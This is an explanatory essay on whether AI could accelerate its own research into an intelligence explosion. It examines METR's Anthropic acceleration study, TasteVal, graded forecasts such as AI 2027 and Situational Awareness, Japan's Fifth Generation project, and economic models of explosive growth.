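Take a research project that lasts ten weeks. Eight of them go on reading, coding and analysis, and for the other two everyone waits for the chips to finish an experiment. If AI does the eight weeks' work 100 times faster, it takes little more than half a day, but the project still takes just over two weeks. In general, speeding up a share s of the work by a factor k speeds up the whole by

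1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s/k]

With s = 0.8 and k = 100, the gain is about 4.8 times, and even infinitely fast AI would only raise it to 5. If s rose to 0.99, the same AI would make the whole project about 50 times faster. The formula, known as Amdahl's law, treats s as fixed, so the argument about bottlenecks is largely about whether AI can also shorten the two weeks of waiting.

AI might speed up its own development by learning more from small experiments. A company can already train tiny models and extrapolate from them to large ones, but nobody knows how large the models can get before the extrapolation fails. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Compute is much less of an obstacle if small experiments remain informative.

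A training run can take three months or more, though a company can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines what happens if each round of using AI to build better AI can't get any shorter. Progress can still be faster than exponential, because each new model may be a bigger improvement than the one before. But it can't grow towards infinity within a finite time, as it does in some economic models, unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. Slow training runs therefore rule out the most extreme kind of explosion but still allow very fast progress.

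### METR's study of Anthropic

The best direct evidence that AI is accelerating AI research comes from inside one company, Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after a little over eleven weeks of access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also reports that METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the work.

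METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

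The pace of AI progress can double without AI being the cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Extra compute for experiments could still be a cause.

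Readers can't check the 80 per cent figure because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters more for the intelligence explosion than the 1.9 figure does. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

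Mowshowitz accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that the released models alone could support a less dramatic explanation, in which Claude Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Only the scores of unreleased models rule this out, and outsiders can't test those models. Anthropic's own estimates also suggest a speedup. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low.

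A doubling of speed is far short of an explosion, because the feedback condition requires the pace to keep rising. If Anthropic stayed at 1.9 times its old pace, progress would be quick but steady, and rivals with similar tools could speed up by as much. One year at a higher speed is too short a record to tell whether the pace will keep rising.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that AI has to speed up researchers' work tenfold to double the overall pace of AI progress. Capability depends on both software and training compute, so if only software is accelerating, it has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Software in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or between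 four and nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

Cotra assumes that extra labour can always compensate for scarce compute to some degree, so faster researchers keep producing faster progress. The bottleneck formula instead implies a limit. If a tenfold speed-up of labour only doubles the overall pace, s is about 0.56, and even infinitely fast researchers would give no more than 2.25 times the original pace. Anthropic would then already have most of the gain it could ever get. Both accounts fit the same two figures. Telling them apart would take evidence on how well labour can replace experiments, which is the kind of thing Anthropic redacted.

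Reports from staff are weak evidence. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI at work, the median respondent said it made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own employees gave the lowest figures of any group, probably because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated AI's help. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's internal surveys, recommending larger samples and different wording.

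Measures of output are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Code that is longer than necessary raises the figure without being more useful. Controlled trials should be more informative, and METR (2026) found that early-2025 models slowed experienced programmers down while later ones sped them up. But METR no longer considers these trials reliable, because some programmers won't work without AI.

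### Time horizons

METR also tests public models on research and programming tasks, so its results don't depend on what companies choose to disclose. Its original chart showed models' time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but AI remains weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, where a computer can check the answers.

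Long horizons are hard to measure precisely. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the time, METR had few very long tasks, and had often guessed how long a person would need for them instead of timing someone. The human times for the tasks METR added in November are still partly estimates.

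A larger problem is that tasks with checkable answers are also the ones on which companies can most easily train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well when a computer can mark the attempts, as in programming and mathematics, but badly for decisions such as which line of research to pursue, where the result may take a year to arrive and be hard to interpret.

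METR included some tasks of this second sort, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who knew only the trend in time horizons would not have expected either result.

### TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measure the part of research taste that comes after someone has chosen the problem. They keep the test's eight AI research tasks secret so that no model can train on them. In a sample task that isn't part of the test, a model must pick the best 500 million tokens (short pieces of text) of training data from five billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The pages include cookie notices and spam, and contain a hundred times more Mandarin than Zulu.

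The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the results. The model then designs another experiment, and this repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the same thing with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

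The main score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a result and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $280 each, compared with more than $9,000 for the experts. Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the compute bottleneck, since a company whose AI picks experiments twice as well gets twice as much out of the same chips.

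Models now reach a good answer much sooner than they used to, but the quality of the final result has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas. Most adjusted or combined known methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, and forty hours with one chip may not be enough for anyone to invent something. A clearer weakness was that Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models, rarely repeated an experiment to see whether an improvement was luck. The best humans measured the random variation first and ignored any gain smaller than that.

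TasteVal's tasks also give models unusually quick and clear feedback, with scoring that generally takes less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, two models' multipliers roughly halved, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect.

TasteVal makes a large difference to models of the feedback loop. In the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that improvements in taste alone would produce ever-faster progress rises from 51 to 88 per cent when TasteVal's trend is substituted. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, had estimated the loop's strength at about 0.09, below the 0.154 it must exceed to sustain itself. That estimate counted only AI's contribution to labour. Jaffe and Sherburn also count better experiments, and find that the loop would sustain itself over most of the plausible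 range if AI directed every experiment and the company spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of the research budget still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending.

All these calculations assume that AI improves as fast at choosing problems as at working on them, which TasteVal doesn't test. Two other benchmarks suggest that choosing is harder. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models judged which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and another researcher would agree about 77 per cent of the time. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading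 political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. An AI company could still speed up its research a lot by leaving a few people to choose the questions, as long as those people could keep up with the AI.

### A century of progress in a decade

If AI can take over AI research, it might go on to take over research in general. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could then compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Their argument rests on an estimate that the research effort contributed by AI is growing at least 25-fold a year, more than 600 times as fast as human research effort, which on these figures grows about 4 per cent a year. AI contributes very little at first, but at these rates its contribution would soon be substantial.

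They also consider a moderate scenario with no software feedback loop, in which AI research effort grows twelvefold a year. If it began at a thousandth of the human effort, it would match the human effort in less than three years and be twelve times as large a year later. So the argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, which would only make everything happen faster.

If technological progress speeds up at the same rate as research effort grows, fitting a century of progress into a decade would require effort to grow as much each year as it has been growing every ten years, or about 48 per cent a year instead of 4. Twelvefold growth is far more than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research labour would still grow much faster than it ever has.

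The weak point is the assumption that progress keeps pace with research labour, because thinking is only part of research. By the bottleneck formula, if more than a tenth of the work has to go at its old pace, a tenfold speed-up is impossible however clever the AI is. An AI might design a cancer drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need five years to find out whether patients survive that long. Chan and colleagues, who take the intelligence explosion very seriously, accept that slow experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation might prevent even generally superhuman AI from speeding up technology much.

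MacAskill and Moorhouse's supporters can answer that more thinking reduces the time spent waiting for results. Better predictions would let a laboratory skip most of its failed experiments, and it could run the others at the same time. Some fields, such as mathematics, involve little waiting because they don't depend on clinical trials or construction, and AI is already solving long-standing mathematical problems. But skipping failed experiments doesn't shorten the trial of a drug that works. A decade with superhuman researchers could plausibly bring a century of progress in mathematics and software, but perhaps only two or three decades' worth in medicine.

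## How accurate have such forecasts been?

Some older forecasts about AI can now be checked. Forecasters who extended measured trends in AI's abilities have mostly been right about the direction but wrong about the date, sometimes too early and sometimes too late. Predictions about what governments would do have been much less accurate. The best-known earlier forecast that AI would decide which nations prospered, made in 1983, turned out to be wrong.

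### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, makes many dated, numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the ones for 2025 with what happened. Their main measure is a pace-of-progress multiplier, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, AI companies reach $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October, and Lifland and Kokotajlo scored valuation at 0.44.

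In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65 per cent of the scenario's. At that rate, something the scenario places 24 months after its start would take 37 months. They averaged over categories such as compute and revenue so that compute, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not count too heavily. A plain average of the predictions would have given 75 per cent. By August they had more data and raised the estimate to roughly 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the measures and the method of averaging.

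| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The leading American company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals in late 2025 | 0 to 2 months |
| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months, on one index |
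| The Chinese state consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

Some of the scores depend on which version of a prediction one grades. METR's time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error and was the only version most readers had seen.

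The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that AI's speed-up of AI research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, had scored just 17 per cent. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that they had overestimated this speed-up at the start of 2025. Their forecast began too high but rose at about the right rate. This explains the low score but does not fully excuse it, because the higher starting point had helped to make 2027 look plausible. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so the score also comes from comparing one guess with another.

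The failed prediction about China is the most relevant to competition between nations. In the scenario, Beijing merges its AI companies' efforts and gives them priority for compute, which turns a commercial race into one between states. The authors said in August that they weren't experts on China, but would probably have heard if this had happened. They still thought the scenario's estimate that China had 12 per cent of the world's compute was reasonable. They had also expected the leading American company to be secure against professional criminals and disloyal staff by then, but doubted that any company was. Their largest error was predicting that AI would matter more to the public, as the survey they used showed no rise.

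### Would outsiders give the same grades?

Authors who grade their own forecasts can choose which predictions count and how strictly to read them. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) only partly avoids this problem, because its forecasters helped write the scenario's timelines research, though they had always expected slower progress. By April 2026 they thought many details were "scarily close" to reality, and they had moved their own date for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. They also noted that China had done little, which they took as evidence that it would not play a major part.

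*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), whose author has no connection with the project, rates 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and only four as behind. The other 22 either cannot be tested yet or are just starting to show evidence. The 27 are 51 per cent of all the predictions, or 87 per cent of those with a definite verdict. The tracker's author also writes that most of the capability predictions are running behind, which is hard to reconcile with rating only four predictions as behind.

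A forecast written as a story is hard to grade, even for someone with no stake in it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. It acquired this skill as a by-product of learning to program. FutureSearch matched it to a fictional model that becomes a good hacker in late 2025, and so counted the event as some months late. The tracker matched it to a more advanced fictional model from early 2027, and so counted the event as about a year early.

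None of these grades tests the most important part of the scenario, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends, so someone who expected AI to remain an ordinary technology could have made many of the same predictions for 2025.

### Errors in both directions

Members of the AI Futures Project have changed their forecasts repeatedly. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI (defined as AI that equals top experts at nearly everything). His median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 in late 2020 and 2027 in late 2022. During 2025 he pushed it back to December 2030, and Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2035, because progress was a little slower than they had expected and they had revised their model. In the first quarter of 2026 both moved their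 dates about a year and a half earlier, largely because AI had become much better at programming. A government planning around Kokotajlo's median would have had to revise its plan twice in little more than a year.

People who expected slower progress have made larger errors. In 2021 the designers of MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, found that the language model GPT-3 solved about 5 per cent of them. They wrote that "simply increasing budgets and model parameter counts will be impractical" for achieving strong results. Professional forecasters then predicted the best score for June 2022. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner 2024) recounts that the actual score, 50 per cent, was above the top of their range, and that machine-learning researchers had been more pessimistic still. By 2024 models were scoring over 90 per cent. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan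 bet that no AI would get an A on his economics midterm by 2029, and GPT-4 got one about two months later.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median of 2050, and one bad input moved that date by many years. In a retrospective that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander finds that Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But algorithms improved by about 200 per cent a year, not the 30 per cent Cotra had assumed. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of an old image-recognition task. Researchers had already made the easy improvements on that task, but many remained for the most advanced AI.

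The expert panel described earlier has too short a record to grade fairly overall. But its forecast of time horizons already looks too slow, since in May AI reached the level the panel had expected for the end of 2026.

Forecasts of faster progress have not always been more accurate. In a survey about 2025, the typical respondent expected the best model to score 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the top score was 81. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. A reviewer of *AI 2027* in the online magazine Inference called the scenario's revenue assumptions aggressive, but by spring 2026 revenue was ahead of them. The reviewer also doubted that the United States and China would treat AI as a do-or-die arms race, and events so far have fit that view better than the scenario.

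Overall hit rates are hard to interpret. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) counts 31 hits among the 59 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2024, by its own grading. Anyone could get a higher hit rate by making the useless prediction every year that nothing unusual would happen.

### "Situational Awareness" after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of June 2024 is a better test, because it makes predictions about both technology and governments. Its predictions about hardware and money did well. Aschenbrenner predicted that the chip designer Nvidia would take in over $200 billion in 2025, and mocked analysts who expected $120 billion to $130 billion. Nvidia's revenue was $215.9 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026, according to opus.pro's *AI Infrastructure News* (2026).

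Aschenbrenner expected total AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026. As of April, five American companies alone were on course to spend nearly $700 billion that year, though only about $450 billion of that was going directly into AI. Whether investment is ahead of the forecast therefore depends on which spending counts as AI investment.

Aschenbrenner extrapolated that one large technology company would have $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, put the best figure in March at $60 billion and called this the essay's clearest miss. The error is still respectable for a forecast made two years earlier, because revenue was supposed to double every six months, and at that rate a shortfall of less than a factor of two amounts to a delay of a few months.

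*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) assesses eight of the essay's larger claims. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one as wrong. The claim rated wrong is that freely downloadable models would fade while secret methods gave the United States a lasting advantage. In June 2026 the best Chinese models were three to six months behind the leading American ones and much cheaper. A commenter replied that this was still a real gap, and the scorecard's author conceded that "fading" and "having no lasting advantage" were different claims.

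The scorecard rates as on track the claim that AI would "outpace college graduates" by 2025 or 2026. It bases this on tests of office work, where a leading model scored about 83 per cent, which doesn't show that the model could do a graduate's job without supervision. The version of the claim on Aschenbrenner's website says "many college graduates", which is easier to satisfy. Both Harris and the scorecard's author relied heavily on Claude for research, so their grades are not independent of the AI industry, though they are independent of Aschenbrenner.

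The essay's political predictions were much less accurate than its technological ones. According to Dubach's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), eight of its predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true by May 2026, and eight of those about politics and economics had proved false. Dubach's explanation is that computing trends and total investment follow fairly regular curves, while politics depends on elections and on who holds office. The boldest political prediction, a government-led AGI project in the United States by 2027 or 2028, could still come true.

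The claim that superintelligence would give one country control over the others depends on predictions about both the growth of compute and the political effects of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's success in predicting Nvidia's revenue is a good reason to take seriously a forecast of how much compute companies will have in 2028. It gives little support to the political prediction, because no forecast of that kind has yet been tested.

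### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Governments have faced a forecast like this before. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year plan to build machines that could reason. Ordinary people were supposed to be able to talk to the machines and use them to translate between Japanese and English. A new institute in Tokyo, led by Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed young researchers from Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and other companies.

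The project relied on logic programming, in which people give a computer facts and rules and it works out what follows. For example, given that Kenji is Yumi's father, Yumi is Aiko's mother, and a parent's father is a grandfather, the computer deduces that Kenji is Aiko's grandfather. Computers of the time could perform perhaps 100,000 such steps a second at best. The Japanese wanted at least 100 million, and planned to reach that speed by running many processors at once.

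In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan's plan threatened the United States' lead in computing, and they called for a national effort in response. They argued that knowledge would replace land, labour and capital as the source of national wealth, and that the country that led in machines for processing it would lead the world economy. Much of their argument resembles those made in 2026 about superintelligence, with China in Japan's place.

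The American and British governments responded within about a year. The American defence research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993. DARPA also had military reasons for the programme, but the Japanese threat helped it to get the money. The agency promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Britain's Alvey Programme ran for about five years and cost £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million and industry the rest. It covered chips, software engineering, reasoning systems and ways for people to interact with computers.

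Japan spent more than $400 million on the project. Its researchers built working parallel machines, some with hundreds of processors, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them. Ordinary computers had become fast and cheap enough to run the same programs, and nobody had found a way to write down enough rules for a machine to handle everyday language. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the ministry was offering the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners.

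The American programme did not produce machine intelligence either. Its vehicle could follow a road slowly in good conditions, and DARPA dropped the vehicle before the end of the decade. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002) nevertheless credits the programme with advances in parallel computing and other components. The programme also supported self-driving vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon University that proved useful much later.

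An official evaluation of Britain's Alvey programme by Ken Guy, Luke Georghiou and colleagues (1991) found that it had got universities and companies to work together but had not made the country's computer industry more competitive. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies behind the Japanese project, bought 80 per cent of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker and a leading participant in Alvey.

The United States kept its lead in computing, but mainly through personal computers, packaged software and later the internet. None of the three programmes had focused mainly on these. The forecast was wrong about which technology would matter, so the spending it inspired went largely to technologies that mattered less.

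### How far does the parallel hold?

The comparison between Japan's Fifth Generation project and today's AI is weakest on capabilities. In 1983 Feigenbaum and McCorduck extrapolated from expert systems, programs that gave advice in a narrow field such as diagnosing blood infections. Today's models already write most of the code at a leading AI company, and customers pay tens of billions of dollars a year for them. The Japanese ministry also had to choose a method and stay with it for a decade, whereas several companies now compete and can drop an approach when it stops working. The project's failure is therefore little reason to expect today's AI to stall.

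Japan's machines of the 1980s never worked as planned, so nobody found out whether they would have made the country dominant. The episode therefore did not test whether capable AI produces a leading economy, which is an assumption behind today's dominance claim.

The American and British governments' reaction does hold a lesson for today. They responded to a plan years before there were results to judge, and a rival's ambitious plan turned out to be poor evidence that the rival would succeed. Anyone who cites Chinese intentions as a reason for a crash programme should have to show what China has built.

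Aschenbrenner prefers a different precedent, the atomic bomb. A few physicists saw early that a bomb was possible, and officials ignored them. The physicist Leo Szilard thought this delayed the American project by at least a year. The alarming forecast was right, and officials should have responded faster. One precedent on each side is too little evidence to estimate how often such warnings come true, and people tend to remember the bomb because it worked.

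### Who gains from the forecasts?

Feigenbaum had helped found two companies that sold the kind of AI he said would decide the fate of nations. Similar financial interests are common now. Aschenbrenner had already founded an investment firm focused on AGI when his essay appeared, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). By October 2025 the firm was a hedge fund worth $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The essay contains a hint for investors: "Those with situational awareness bought much lower than you".

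Investors have a reason to be accurate, because bad forecasts lose them money. But a fund that already owns the shares can also profit when other people believe the forecast, whether or not it proves true. And no bet on AI companies rewards investors for correctly predicting which country will become dominant.

Heads of AI companies have more direct reasons to predict that powerful AI is near. The prediction attracts investors and staff, and talk of a race with China may win them cheaper electricity or lighter regulation. Officials and contractors can also gain, as DARPA did from the fear of Japan.

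Campaigners for regulation need people to believe that AI will be dangerous soon, because otherwise there is no hurry to regulate it. The AI Futures Project publishes proposals for regulating AI alongside its forecasts, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Opponents of regulation benefit if people believe the dangers are distant or imaginary. Academics whose reputations rest on other methods may be slow to admit that the current ones work.

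Forecasters' conduct is sometimes evidence against the suspicion that they shape their forecasts to suit a cause. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later throughout 2025, although earlier dates would have helped their cause. Newspapers reported that the expert who had predicted doom was backing down.

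## Would superintelligence make the country that builds it much richer than others?

The American economy grew by about 2.4 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025. Predictions of its growth with very capable AI range from almost the same rate to 30 per cent a year. A country that grows at 3.5 per cent a year instead of 2.5 has an economy about 27 per cent larger after 25 years (1.035²⁵ ÷ 1.025²⁵). Rivals would notice that difference, but countries have coexisted with much larger ones. At 30 per cent a year, output doubles in less than three years. If the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output, were the only country growing at that rate, its output would overtake that of the rest of the world combined in about five years.

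### The case for explosive growth

Economies can add machines much faster than they can add workers. After a good year, a furniture maker can buy a second saw within a week, but the person who will operate it took about twenty years to grow up and train. If AI and robots could replace people in nearly all work, including invention, this limit would disappear. Companies could spend part of their output on more AI workers, which would produce more output to spend on still more AI workers.

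Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) work through several versions of this argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They call growth explosive when yearly world output is at least 30 per cent above its previous record.

One version depends on invention. Once someone has designed a better battery, every factory can use the design. So if an economy doubles its workers and machines, output roughly doubles even with the old designs, and the extra researchers' inventions raise it further. In symbols,

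output = A × K^β

where A is the level of technology, K is everything the economy can build more of (including AI workers), and β measures how much extra K helps. Growth keeps accelerating if β plus the returns to research is more than 1. The returns to research play the same part here as r did for AI software. The estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the American economy is only 0.32, because new ideas have become so hard to find. Even so, β only has to exceed 0.68, which means that doubling all the workers and machines would have to raise output by a little over 60 per cent. That is a modest requirement, unless output also depends heavily on something nobody can build more of, such as land.

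Growth could be explosive even if nobody invented anything, provided AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would exceed 30 per cent a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimate that in 2023 the chips and electricity needed to match one human brain cost about $15,000. At that price an investment rate of 20 per cent is enough, and Western countries have often invested that much. But estimates of how much computing a brain does vary widely. If the true figure is ten times as high, each worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. At the rate chip prices were falling, they would need about eight years to make up for that factor of ten. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. An industrial welding robot alone costs around $100,000,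 so the result suits bookkeeping better than roofing.

The remaining version is a one-off jump. Suppose AI takes over most tasks and does them almost without limit, while people move to the fraction f that it can't do. Output is then multiplied by

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly the economy needs every task. With f at 10 per cent and ρ at −1, which is within the range that Erdil and Besiroglu find plausible, output rises 100-fold. If no task could make up for a shortage of another, it would rise only tenfold, as in the bottleneck formula. Speed matters too: a 100-fold rise over ten years is growth of 58 per cent a year, but over twenty years it is 26 per cent, which is no longer explosive by their definition. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument least, because the work AI can do is limited by the supply of chips. They estimated that all the world's computing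 hardware in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of AI and the economy, combines these ideas in a feedback loop. Investment in chips and research raises "effective compute", which is processing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute allows AI to automate more kinds of task and adds digital workers to each one. Output rises, and the economy reinvests part of it in AI. The model includes some limits that slow growth, such as the extra cost of building quickly, and users can add a fixed resource such as land.

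The model's simplifications mostly favour fast growth. It assumes that effective compute determines what AI can do, so a shortage of training data never slows progress. The list of tasks for AI to automate is fixed, and people never invent new ones. A single benevolent planner decides how much to invest and, in the basic version, knows in advance how well AI will work. A real pension fund doesn't know this and would probably invest less. Users can account for this uncertainty with an optional setting. One simplification, leaving out all technological progress unrelated to AI, makes growth slower.

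Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against confidence in that estimate because it applies growth models to conditions in which nobody has tested them. Their argument and GATE also treat the world as one economy. World growth of 30 per cent might mean that every country grows by 30 per cent, or that one grows several times as fast while the others hardly grow. The models show how AI could make the world rich, but they don't explain why the wealth would stay in one country, as the dominance claim requires.

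### What could hold growth back

Energy and land would eventually limit growth. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and towns and cities cover only about 1.5 per cent of habitable land. So output could grow perhaps a hundredfold before energy or land ran short, even with no gains in efficiency. The speed of construction is a more serious limit. China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year for long periods, and by about 15 per cent in its best years. Explosive growth requires about 30 per cent a year, and mines, power stations and ports would have to be built at that pace as well as data centres. Erdil and Besiroglu find this believable because AI would help with the building. But until robots can pour concrete and string power lines, AI can help mainly with design and paperwork.

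Tasks that resist automation may matter even more, because of what economists call Baumol's cost disease. Suppose AI makes software and legal advice almost free, but nurses can still look after only as many patients as before. People then spend a smaller share of their income on software and a larger share on nursing, so the part of the economy that isn't improving makes up more and more of the total. In a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, an economy can automate almost everything and still grow slowly for this reason. AI that nobody trusts to work unsupervised has a similar effect, because supervising it is a task that a person still has to do. If people had to keep a quarter of all tasks, and ρ were −2, the one-off jump would be eightfold instead of 100-fold.

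Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable to automate, because automating each one removes a bottleneck. Steady automation would therefore produce slow growth for years and extremely fast growth near the end. This is a good answer if automation reaches the last tasks. Their argument also means slow growth now is poor evidence against explosive growth later, which makes their theory hard to test in advance.

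In the best-known sceptical estimate, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital), or 0.7 per cent over ten years. He started from the tasks that AI could help with at the time and found that most were either of low value or beyond what AI could do reliably. According to *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), he concluded that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains". The estimate did not cover superintelligence, and it is now mainly of historical interest because AI can do far more than it could in 2024.

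Later estimates differ from each other almost as much as from Acemoglu's. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model projected that AI would make the American economy 1.5 per cent larger by 2035 and 3.7 per cent larger by 2075. That year an OECD team expected AI to add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth over a decade in the countries most exposed to it.

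Sceptics now emphasise slow adoption more than the limits of what AI can do. Syverson (2026) calls AI plausibly the newest general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses throughout the economy, like electricity or the computer. Such technologies have raised productivity growth, but usually after a long delay. Commercial power stations opened in the 1880s, yet American factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. The economic historian Paul David, quoted in Rinehart's (2026) testimony to a Senate committee, called the electrified factory "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Factory owners had to tear out the shafts and belts that had carried power from a single steam engine, and often needed a different building. AI workers might shorten such delays by planning the changes themselves, but somebody would still have to approve the plan, pay for it and stop production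 while the work was done.

### What economists expect

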